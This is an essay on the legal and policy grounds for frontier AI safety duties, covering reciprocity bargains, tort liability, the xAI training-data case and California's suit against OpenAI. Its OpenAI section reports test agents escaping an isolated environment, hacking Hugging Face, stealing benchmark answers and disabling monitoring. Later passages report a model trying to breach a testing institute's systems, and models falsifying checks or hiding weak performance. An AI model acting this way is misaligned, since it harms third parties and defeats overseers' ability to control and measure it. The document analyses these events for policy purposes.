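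A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the date of filing, in exchange for publishing a description from which a skilled person could make and use it. Inventors who dislike these terms can keep their inventions secret, but the law then won't protect them from a rival who discovers the same thing independently. The state gets the information without forcing anyone to disclose it, by offering a right that only the state can grant. Transparency obligations for AI developers could work similarly, but companies would have to value the reward more than their secrets.

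Governments have sometimes renegotiated old arrangements. For decades, American regulators let the telephone company AT&T operate as a monopoly with a return of about 7% on invested capital, and telephone customers paid for the research at its Bell Labs. Armstrong (2026), in *The Private Capture of Public Genius*, compares Bell Labs with today's AI companies and describes how the government settled a long antitrust dispute with AT&T in January 1956. AT&T kept its equipment maker, Western Electric. In exchange, it licensed all 7,820 of its unexpired patents free of charge to any American firm and agreed to stay out of every business except telecommunications. About 69% of the patents had little to do with telecoms, and the first commercial chip makers benefited from them. The public got the use of inventions that telephone customers had funded, which is close to what people who want a return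 on public research ask for. But the government won those terms by agreeing to drop a lawsuit, and they required AT&T to share technology, not to meet safety obligations.

The legal scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain applied the idea to online platforms in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (The Atlantic, 2016). They thought companies that hold personal data should owe their users duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. A company that joined the bargain would follow fair privacy and security practices, disclose breaches, and promise not to use the data to discriminate unfairly against users or abuse their trust. In return, federal law would preempt many state and local rules. Congress had struck a similar bargain in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which shields platforms from copyright claims over users' posts if they remove infringing material on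 request.

Congress never enacted this bargain. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's duties to its users would conflict with its directors' duties to shareholders. The offer of preemption was also weak, because in 2016 few states had privacy laws that a platform would give up much to escape. Three states now regulate frontier models, so preemption would be worth more to an AI developer.

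### Whether firms refuse the terms

A bargain fails if companies would rather go without the benefit. The best-known evidence that they might comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. In 1989, after public anger over the price of the HIV drug AZT, NIH added a "reasonable pricing" clause to its cooperative research agreements. Under these agreements, a company works with government scientists and can get an exclusive licence to what they invent. The clause required a reasonable relationship between a drug's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, dropped the clause in April 1995, saying it had driven companies away from useful collaborations with no offsetting benefit to the public.

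NIH signed roughly 30 to 40 new agreements a year in the early 1990s, then more than 80 in 1996 and about 150 in 1997. These figures seem to support him, but Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, has pointed out that much of the rise came from a new, simpler kind of agreement for sharing research materials, which NIH had begun to include in its count. Agreements for joint research, the kind the clause was supposed to have discouraged, grew much less.

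The clause was also poorly designed. NIH never defined a reasonable price, so a company that signed could not know how the clause would limit the revenue that had drawn it to the project. A duty to run specified safety tests costs time and money but leaves a developer free to set its prices. The companies that avoided NIH could also do the research alone or with a university, whereas a developer that wants immunity from a state's courts has to get it from a legislature. The NIH episode is therefore reasonable evidence that vague conditions on future income put some firms off, but weak evidence about how frontier developers would respond to precise safety duties.

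### The limits in American law

A state has no duty to give a developer free computing time, but it may not offer that time on condition that the developer never criticise the governor. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, a government may not make someone give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit if the condition fails the tests that courts apply, which vary with the right at stake.

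The decision most favourable to a disclosure bargain is *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticides. A company must register a pesticide and submit health, safety and environmental data before selling it in the United States, and a 1978 amendment allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to release much of that data to the public. Monsanto complained that the government was taking its trade secrets without paying for them. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes property for public use. But it held that a company that submits data voluntarily, knowing the conditions, loses nothing it could reasonably have expected to keep, as long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate public interest. The Court noted that Monsanto had continued to invest in research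 and submit data after the 1978 amendment, which suggested that the company found the exchange worthwhile.

The Court made an exception for data submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the law expressly promised companies that the EPA would not disclose data they designated as trade secrets. Disclosing that data could be a taking, and Monsanto could sue for compensation. The Court found no taking for data submitted before that period, when Congress had promised nothing either way, because a company in a heavily regulated industry should have seen that disclosure might come. For AI developers, this means a government can set demanding terms, but it has to set them before the company does its part, and it may owe compensation if it breaks an explicit promise.

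The Court narrowed this reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep prices up, a federal programme made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% of it in one year. The Horne family refused and received a heavy fine. Citing the pesticide case, the government argued that the growers had accepted the rule by choosing to sell raisins. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected this, writing that selling produce across state lines is not "a special governmental benefit that the Government may hold hostage". He said the pesticide case was different because it involved hazardous products and information about their hazards.

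Two decisions about building permits set a stricter test for conditions that require people to give up land. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), officials would let a family rebuild its beach house only if the family let the public walk across its beach. The Court found no real connection between that demand and the officials' stated concern that the house would block the view of the sea from the road. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), a city would let a shop owner enlarge her store only if she gave up land for a drainage area and a cycle path. The Court required a "rough proportionality" between what the city demanded and the effects of the development. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the Court held that these rules also apply to conditions imposed by legislatures.

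The permit cases concern land, and in the pesticide case the Court required only a rational relation, so judges might apply the looser standard to a disclosure condition. The stricter test is still a useful check on whether an AI bargain is fair. A law that shielded developers from liability for catastrophic accidents in return for testing against such accidents would pass easily, but a tax credit for data centres in return for a list of training sources would be harder to defend, because the benefit has little to do with the duty.

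A separate limit on funding conditions is that the government may define what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. In 2003 Congress offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, provided that they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). By that standard, a state could require safety reports on a model that a company trained on a public computing cluster. It would have a much weaker case for requiring the company to declare, as its own view, that advanced AI threatens humanity.

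### California's training-data law and the xAI case

Several of these limits now bear on California's AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, developers that offer generative AI to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop their models. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law covers models released since January 2022, applies to developers of any size, and has no exemption for trade secrets. It concerns training data rather than dangerous capabilities.

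Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day. Its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the law takes the company's trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. It also argues that consumers care about how a model performs, and that rivals would be the main readers of the summaries.

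The company relied on the part of the pesticide decision that favoured Monsanto. It said it began investing in its datasets in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced the bill, and had no reason to expect that the state would later require it to reveal them. It also cited *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 appeals court ruling against a Massachusetts law that would have exposed cigarette ingredients. The lead opinion in that case required more than "a possible beneficial effect" before a state could destroy valuable trade secrets.

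Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too abstract. In its complaint, xAI conceded that many developers' datasets overlap and did not allege that its data sources or cleaning methods were unusual.

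The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Judges review rules on commercial speech less strictly than other speech rules, and Bernal thought AB 2013 probably fell into this category because buyers could use the summaries to choose between models. The state still had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. According to extracts from the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had produced more evidence. That wasn't enough for an injunction, which requires a likelihood of winning.

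xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to overturn the order on 18 November 2026. The court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so the law remains in force.

Another Ninth Circuit decision, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), is important for both sides. Oregon requires drug makers to report the reasons for large price increases to a state agency, which can publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it. A divided panel upheld the reporting rule. The judges thought it relevant that companies report to the state, which then publishes the information, and don't have to address the public themselves. They also rejected the claim that every publication of a trade secret would be a taking, although a company could still challenge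 a particular one. The agency had never used its power to publish any of the thousands of claimed secrets it held.

Bernal treated AB 2013 differently from the Oregon rule because developers must post the summaries on their own websites. On that reasoning, SB 53's confidential incident reports to the state would be easier to defend than its requirement that developers publish safety frameworks. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives two reasons to think the frontier laws are less vulnerable to legal challenge than AB 2013 overall. They protect a much more obvious interest, preventing mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and they exempt trade secrets from disclosure.

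The drug makers' trade association, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon decision. It objects that, under the Ninth Circuit's ruling, companies in highly regulated industries cannot expect any protection for their secrets. On 22 June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its views, which they do in about a dozen cases a year, according to Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*. If they take the case, they could decide how far entering a regulated industry counts as agreeing to its disclosure rules. That question is harder for AI than for drugs, because drug companies have faced detailed regulation for generations, while xAI started work in 2023 under hardly any rules specific to AI. But Hattingh argues that because the industry is so new, nobody could reasonably assume it would stay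 unregulated.

### Whether California granted anything

Hattingh suggests that California could defend AB 2013 as a condition of doing business in the state, a bargain that companies are free to decline. He also notes that companies cannot go back and decline it for models they have already released since 2022. Even for future models, California gives developers nothing in return, because they could already sell to Californians. The *Horne* decision makes it risky to call ordinary selling a government benefit.

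Defenders of AB 2013 justify it by the public's need for information, not as part of an exchange. California told the Ninth Circuit that it has an important interest in providing transparency to the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the summaries the law requires to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that users need the information as consumers and citizens. A food company lists its ingredients because people eat the food, not to repay the state for letting it sell the food. These defences would support AB 2013 even if every developer had paid for all its data.

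To make a real offer, a state needs something that the company doesn't already have. Immunity from lawsuits, preemption of other laws, public computing time and government contracts all qualify. General advantages of corporate law, such as limited liability, are less useful because every company has them, so using them to justify safety obligations would impose the same obligations on any incorporated business, including a florist.

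A legislature could also take away an existing protection and offer it back on terms. Whether that is an offer or a threat depends on whether the legislature had good reason to remove the protection. If it created a new liability only so it could offer an exemption on terms, the developer would have been better off without the bargain. If victims of AI accidents ought to be able to sue anyway, an exemption is a real concession, and the legislature can fairly ask for something in return. The bargain argument doesn't show which case applies, because that depends on what developers owed the victims before the offer.

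A company may also be free to refuse a benefit in law but not in practice. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, now negotiates the prices of some drugs, and companies that reject the process must pay heavy taxes or withdraw their products from government programmes. A federal appeals court held in September 2025 that this takes no property because taking part in Medicare is voluntary, as the Washington Legal Foundation's *Bristol Myers Squibb Co. v. Becerra; Janssen v. Becerra* (2025) reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Novo Nordisk Inc. v. Kennedy* (2026) describes the opposing view that the negotiations are illusory and that crippling penalties coerce the companies. A developer facing the loss of the whole Californian market could make the same complaint with more force, because Medicare spends the government's own money, whereas California would be closing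 off private customers.

Market access counts as a benefit in the pesticide case because a state may keep dangerous products off the market until it has seen evidence about them. Roberts relied on that danger to explain why raisins were different. A government that wanted to treat permission to release a frontier model as its side of a bargain would also have to show that the model was dangerous enough to need permission, and its case would then rest mostly on risk. It could offer immunity or public computing without showing this, but the terms would bind only the developers that wanted those benefits.

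## The harm and risk arguments for frontier AI rules

The main alternatives to the reciprocity argument do not depend on what a company has received. According to the harm argument, developers owe duties because their activity injures other people or leaves them to bear its costs. According to the risk argument, the chance and size of future harm justify the duties before anyone gets hurt.

### Mill's harm principle

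The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force people to act against their will only "to prevent harm to others", not for their own good. Because his principle is about preventing harm, it allows the state to act before anyone is hurt, and Mill thought a "definite risk of damage" could be enough for society to step in.

Mill applied the harm principle to the sale of poisons, which most buyers want for innocent purposes and a few want for murder. He opposed rules that would make poison hard for honest buyers to get. But he thought the state could require a warning label, because no honest buyer would want to be unaware of the danger. It could also make sellers keep a register of the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Honest buyers would lose almost nothing, while a murderer would find it harder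 to escape detection. Mill was defending something like transparency obligations for a product with good and bad uses, more than 160 years before SB 53.

Mill also made a reciprocity argument. He wrote that everyone who receives society's protection "owes a return for the benefit", which means respecting other people's rights and doing a fair share of the work of defending society from injury. This return is close to a safety obligation. But everyone who lives under the law owes it, so it gives a state no reason to demand more from an AI company than from a bakery unless the AI company is more dangerous.

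The harm principle doesn't justify preventing every harm. Mill pointed out that a candidate who wins a competitive examination harms the people who lose, and society rightly lets that happen. Anyone who uses the principle to justify regulating AI companies therefore has to explain which harms count. Deaths from a cyberattack on a hospital clearly count, but it is much less clear whether a translator's loss of customers to a chatbot does, since she would have no complaint against a cheaper human rival.

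### External costs and negligence

An external cost is a cost of an activity that falls on people who neither chose it nor are paid for it. The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that producers do too much of something when other people bear part of its cost, and that a tax could correct this. If a factory saves $1 million a year by dumping waste that does $3 million of damage downstream, the factory profits but people are worse off overall.

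Ronald Coase replied in 1960 that protecting one side in such a conflict harms the other. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor who had built a consulting room next door. Stopping the machinery would help the doctor but hurt the confectioner, so the doctor's loss alone doesn't settle which of them should change. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested putting the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. When AI agents break out of a test, that is probably the developer, because it can watch its own agents. Everyone else would have to strengthen every computer connected to the internet.

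Courts shift such costs mainly through tort law, which lets people sue for injuries. The injured person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. Defendants can't escape liability just because their competitors are equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

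According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Proving it may be difficult. *Acting with AI* (2026) explains how agents that run on a schedule, remember earlier sessions and send messages for their users create long and partly opaque chains of cause and effect. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The user, the company that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model could all blame one another.

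These problems do not rule out liability. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as they could if a driverless car ran a red light. California has also barred defendants from arguing, as a defense, that an AI system acted autonomously.

### Strict liability and unequal risks

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the injuries his activity causes, however careful he was. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, because debris may hit a neighbour's house despite every precaution.

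In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the American legal scholar George Fletcher used reciprocity of risk to explain when this is fair. He argued that someone who imposes a risk "greater in degree and different in order" than the risks others impose on him should compensate those it injures. Two pilots who collide in mid-air have endangered each other about equally, so one can recover damages from the other only by proving fault. If a plane crashes into a farmhouse, the farmer can recover without proving fault, because her farming never endangered the pilot. Fletcher explained negligence the same way, since careless drivers add to the risk that drivers ordinarily impose on each other.

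The farmer's claim depends only on the unequal risk, so she doesn't have to show that the pilot benefited from her farm. A frontier developer fits the theory well because its models might expose a hospital to a serious cyberattack, while the hospital poses no comparable risk to the developer. If agents from two AI companies broke into each other's systems, the companies would be more like the two pilots.

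A different tort argument does mention a benefit. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam engine travelling on a road burned a haystack. The English court held that a person who uses a dangerous machine "should pay for the damage which it occasions", and reasoned that if the machine earned too little to cover the damage, the public was better off without it. The benefit is the owner's profit from the dangerous activity, so the argument is still about who should bear the activity's costs. It doesn't require the owner to owe a debt for earlier help.

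Fletcher excused defendants who could not have known about the risk, so some AI companies might plead that nobody foresaw what their models could do. Courts may also stop treating a risk as abnormal once it becomes common. Under the latest Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often consult, an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more companies catch up, which would weaken the case for strict liability in court. The case would weaken less on Fletcher's view, because a hospital still wouldn't endanger AI developers, however many developers there were.

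Strict liability answers four of the five questions about a duty quite precisely. Whoever imposes the unequal risk owes the victims the amount of their losses, and new liability stops when the dangerous activity does. The fifth question, what the developer owes, is harder because strict liability requires compensation after an accident. It supports safety testing only indirectly, by giving a company that expects to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them.

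### Weil's proposals and the case for negligence

The law professor Gabriel Weil has tried to make that indirect incentive strong enough for catastrophic risks. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed strict liability for training and deploying advanced models because he considers these activities abnormally dangerous. He also wanted developers to carry liability insurance that increased with their models' dangerous capabilities, so that insurers would have a reason to check on the developers.

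Weil's most unusual proposal concerns punitive damages, which courts normally reserve for malicious or reckless conduct. He would allow them without malice or recklessness if a smaller accident showed that the developer had risked a harm too large to compensate. Suppose that a certain kind of accident usually costs $1 million, but about one in a thousand costs $100 billion, more than any court could collect. Spreading the uncollectible loss over the ordinary accidents would add about $100 million to the damages for each one. The company would then pay for the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or kill the people it would owe.

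Ramakrishnan defends the negligence standard against proposals like these. He gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses his new skills to hack into a crypto wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, which Ramakrishnan thinks almost no court would accept. Under the same rule, a developer would have to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine, so it would train its model to refuse far more often than is good for people.

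He reasons that developers capture only some of the benefits of their models, so a company that has to pay for all the harm will hold back useful products. In response, Weil proposes separate subsidies for beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised company would avoid any particular answer that might lead to a lawsuit. A subsidy precise enough to prevent this would be very hard to administer.

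Weil and some others would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan objects that courts would struggle to decide which capabilities qualify. Carrying out a cyberattack on a power grid without human help would presumably count, but it is unclear whether finding flaws in complicated software, or in simple software, should. He also thinks releasing a model with hacking skills might be justified if it helped defenders more than attackers.

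Fletcher would say that justifying an activity settles less than Ramakrishnan thinks. Even if a tunnel is worth building, a family whose house the blasting damaged can still ask why they should pay for the damage. Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside such questions of fairness between individuals, partly because he thinks preventing enormous harms could outweigh them. Courts may share his caution. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful.

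Negligence can also be easier for victims to prove than it sounds. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to kill himself. But he admits a larger gap, which is that negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss or emotional distress. Courts would have to extend the duty of care before someone defrauded by a sales agent could recover damages.

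### Damage that no company could pay for

Liability can compensate victims only up to the amount a developer can pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. No AI company could cover a loss on the pandemic's scale. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it can't pay what a court orders. The victims then go uncompensated, and the company has little financial reason to prevent the part of the damage that exceeds its assets.

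Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, the others would cover the remainder, with riskier companies paying larger shares. A formula could estimate each company's risk from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. He borrows the idea from American state guaranty funds, in which insurance companies cover the claims of a member that fails. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on audits.

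Companies might take more risks if they expected competitors to pay for some of the damage. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make the others contribute only after the responsible company has exhausted its own ability to pay. He hesitates over this because bankruptcy might pass a company's staff and technology to less careful owners, and he suggests alternatives such as a fixed sum or loans that the company would have to repay. The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law working well, because the others would rarely have to pay if courts rarely found the first company liable.

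The harm argument doesn't easily justify making a careful developer pay for an accident at another company. The careful developer caused none of the damage and owes the victims no more than other bystanders do. Friedman instead justifies such a scheme by the incentives it would create. A developer could also accept it as a fair way to pool a danger that all the companies help to create. Even then, the victims would receive money only after the catastrophe, and money doesn't make up for thousands of deaths.

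### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models, without their usual safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. Hundreds of AI agents running on those models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, for about two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of the test, but not to break into another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

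California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information.

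The case is a good test of the harm argument because an injury has occurred and the victim had no part in the testing. Bonta argues that people who use the internet shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is nearly a textbook description of an external cost. He thinks AI companies have to work safely "like any business" because their work is dangerous. His allegations don't depend on OpenAI having trained on public data.

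Ordinary tort claims would be harder to win. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants courts to apply strict liability to incidents like this one, but concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage rather than stolen data. He described the data the agents were known to have taken by late July as fairly harmless because it was answers to a hacking benchmark. Florida's June suit over ChatGPT included a strict liability claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

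Bonta instead alleges a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as safe streets or clean air. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, reasoning that nuisance law was not meant for the sale of lawful products. The California precedent helps Bonta more, and his case doesn't depend on a sale, since the agents attacked while OpenAI was still testing them.

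The remedies sought go well beyond compensation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky. An order to test models more safely would be a court-imposed safety obligation based on harm, but it would bind only OpenAI. A company spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If that is right, the harm argument has been applied only to the developer whose agents were caught, and not to equally dangerous testing elsewhere.

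Much of Bonta's case is about danger rather than past damage, and other states have emphasized danger even more. A coalition of states has accused OpenAI of posing "an imminent risk of substantial harm", according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office. These officials can point to an actual attack, but they worry most about a worse one.

The suit also illustrates a drawback of relying on liability, which is that a developer's disclosures can be used against it. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had managed to disable monitoring, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or reveal the risks they know least about. Because society depends on the same companies to find those risks, he concludes that liability needs support from rules that apply before harm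 occurs, with government or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly.

### Duties before anyone gets hurt

A small calculation shows how a risk can justify a duty when nobody has come to harm. The numbers are invented. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss:

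0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

Suppose also that $20 million of testing and safeguards would halve the probability. The expected loss would fall by half, to $50 million, so the precautions would save $50 million on average, more than they cost. On these figures, a law requiring them is justified, even though 999 out of 1,000 such releases would have caused no disaster without it. Judges reason similarly in negligence cases. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the injury multiplied by its probability.

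With the same figures, the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough. If the developer has only $10 billion, it would expect to pay, on average, $10 million without the precautions and $5 million with them, so it would spend $20 million to save $5 million. A company that cared only about profit would skip the precautions, although the public would be $30 million better off with them.

The justification depends heavily on the probability. At 1 in 2,500, the precautions break even, and at 1 in 10,000 they cost four times what they save. Nobody knows the true figure for a real model. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI would cause an extinction-level event, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. Those answers concern AI as a whole, so they can't be used in a calculation about a single release, but they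 suggest how widely informed people disagree. This disagreement is a reason to make developers assess the risk, because an inexpensive test could show whether the expensive precautions are necessary.

The risk argument became influential in AI policy through *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI. The paper argued that waiting for harm is risky with frontier models because dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and capabilities can spread quickly to other developers and users. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement, possibly including licences. Developers would assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, use the results to decide whether to release it, and monitor it afterwards.

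Much of this has since become law in California, New York and Illinois, though without the licences. The Hugging Face break-in also supports part of the 2023 argument, since the agents did things that OpenAI had not expected or did not notice in time. That argument mainly concerned models that a company was about to release. By 2026 models were already dangerous inside the companies, and a rule that applied only at release would have missed the July attack. Harm-based law has a related gap. Ramakrishnan explains that product liability generally doesn't cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

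### Thresholds and the supply of safety

A regulator can't examine every AI model, so risk-based rules need a way to select which ones to examine. Training compute is a practical criterion because a developer can estimate it before training begins, it's easier to measure than danger, and a high threshold exempts nearly all universities and small businesses. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold for federal reporting at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws still use the same number.

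Compute is still only a proxy for danger. Friedman warns that a fixed threshold for model size could soon cover too few models, as new designs achieve dangerous capabilities at smaller scales, and the same applies to compute. A compute threshold can also cover too many, because a large model trained to predict the weather might exceed it without helping anyone build a weapon. A capability threshold is tied more directly to the danger, such as whether a model can help a beginner make a pathogen. But someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies. Lawmakers have largely combined the two, using compute to decide which companies must test for dangerous capabilities and the test results to guide which precautions those companies take.

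Risk-based duties can also make up for a shortage of safety research. A tool for detecting deceptive behaviour in models is close to a public good once its inventor publishes it, so the inventor pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. Friedman adds that developers are racing one another, so a company that moves staff and computing power to safety risks falling behind. Each might prefer that all of them take more care, yet be unwilling to go first. A rule that binds all of them removes that problem.

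The shortage of safety research doesn't by itself show that developers should pay for it. Governments usually fund public goods such as lighthouses and basic science from taxes, and they could fund safety research the same way. According to the risk argument, developers should pay because they create the danger that the research is meant to reduce. This argument is stronger for testing a company's own models than for general research, since a developer is much less responsible for a rival's model.

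### What risk regulation leaves out

The law professor Margot Kaminski criticised this approach in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). She argued that treating AI's harms as risks is a choice that brings in habits from fields such as environmental and financial regulation. Regulators tend to try to make a technology safe enough to use and seldom ask whether people should use it at all. They also deal better with harms they can count than with harms such as humiliation or loss of privacy. The question of how much danger a society should accept can then seem like a technical one for engineers.

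Kaminski also pointed out that risk regulation usually does nothing to compensate injured people. A developer could follow its safety framework, file every report and still release a model that helped someone poison a town's water. The residents would need tort law to get any compensation. Tort suits also reveal mistakes that regulators missed, and Kaminski thought that the usual forms of AI risk regulation lacked this feedback. Her criticism is the best reason for keeping liability alongside the new duties. It counts less against the duties themselves, since a state can have both, as California does.

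Measuring dangerous capabilities has become a more serious problem since she wrote. In the July break-in, the agents took answers to the sort of test that developers use to measure hacking skill. If a model steals the answers, its score no longer measures how well it solves the problems, even if the theft reveals something worse. Porcaro reports a similar case at the UK's AI Security Institute, where a model tried to breach the institute's testing systems to find answers to an impossible benchmark.

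Ramakrishnan collects other evidence from 2026. Researchers at Stanford University concluded in that year's *AI Index* that capabilities were outpacing the benchmarks used to measure them. Developers also told METR, which evaluates AI models, about models that falsified checks on their work or deceived people to hide poor performance. A model that hides what it can do could score below a capability threshold that it should have crossed. Other researchers have argued that experiments on deceptive AI have not yet produced strong enough evidence, so tests might also exaggerate some dangers.

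These doubts make it harder to justify a precise duty, such as a ban on releasing any model that scores above 70% on a particular test. They are less of a problem for duties to report incidents or admit outside auditors, which are valuable because nobody can yet measure the danger well. They also leave the risk argument open to abuse. A government could impose heavy restrictions by citing a danger it can't demonstrate, and a company could treat the lack of a reliable measurement as proof that its model is safe.

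### Duties that need no debt

Together the harm and risk arguments explain most of what frontier laws require. A developer that had licensed all its training data and funded all its own research could still lose control of an agent, so it would owe the same tests as its rivals. Paying every writer whose work it had copied would settle a developer's debt to them, but it would not make the model any less dangerous.

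Harm and risk arguments also explain why the law gives the same protection to a novelist whose books trained a model and a farmer who never wrote anything online. The amount of care owed to each depends on the harm they could suffer, so nobody has to estimate how much of the model's value came from either of them.

The harm and risk arguments offer a reason why developers, rather than taxpayers, should pay to produce the needed evidence. A company that wants to run hundreds of agents with hacking skills creates the uncertainty about what they might do, and it will keep most of the profits if nothing goes wrong. It is fair for the company to pay to find out how dangerous they are, just as a mining company pays for a survey before blasting near a village.

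## The case that developers owe no special debt

Someone can fully accept the risk argument and still think that AI companies owe the public nothing for the data and research they used. Some critics of the reciprocity argument deny the debt as part of a case against special rules for these companies. Others want strict rules but think a debt is a poor reason for them, because companies can repay debts.

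### Taxes and the benefits everyone uses

Governments pay for roads, courts and basic science so that people will use them. A bakery delivers by road, sues customers who don't pay and relies on a century of published research into yeast. Few people conclude that it owes the public more than taxes and obedience to the law. An AI developer that reads published papers is using public goods in the same way. If using public goods creates a debt, nearly every firm has one, so the debt can't explain why a handful of companies should have special duties.

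The argument that companies owe the public for what it provides them is older than the AI debate. Elizabeth Warren, campaigning for the US Senate in 2011, argued that factory owners should pay some of their gains forward to the next generation because other people had paid for their roads and their workers' education. Critics replied that the owners had paid for the roads too. Both sides were arguing about money. The state inspects factory boilers because they can explode, and neither side suggested that the roads were a reason to do so.

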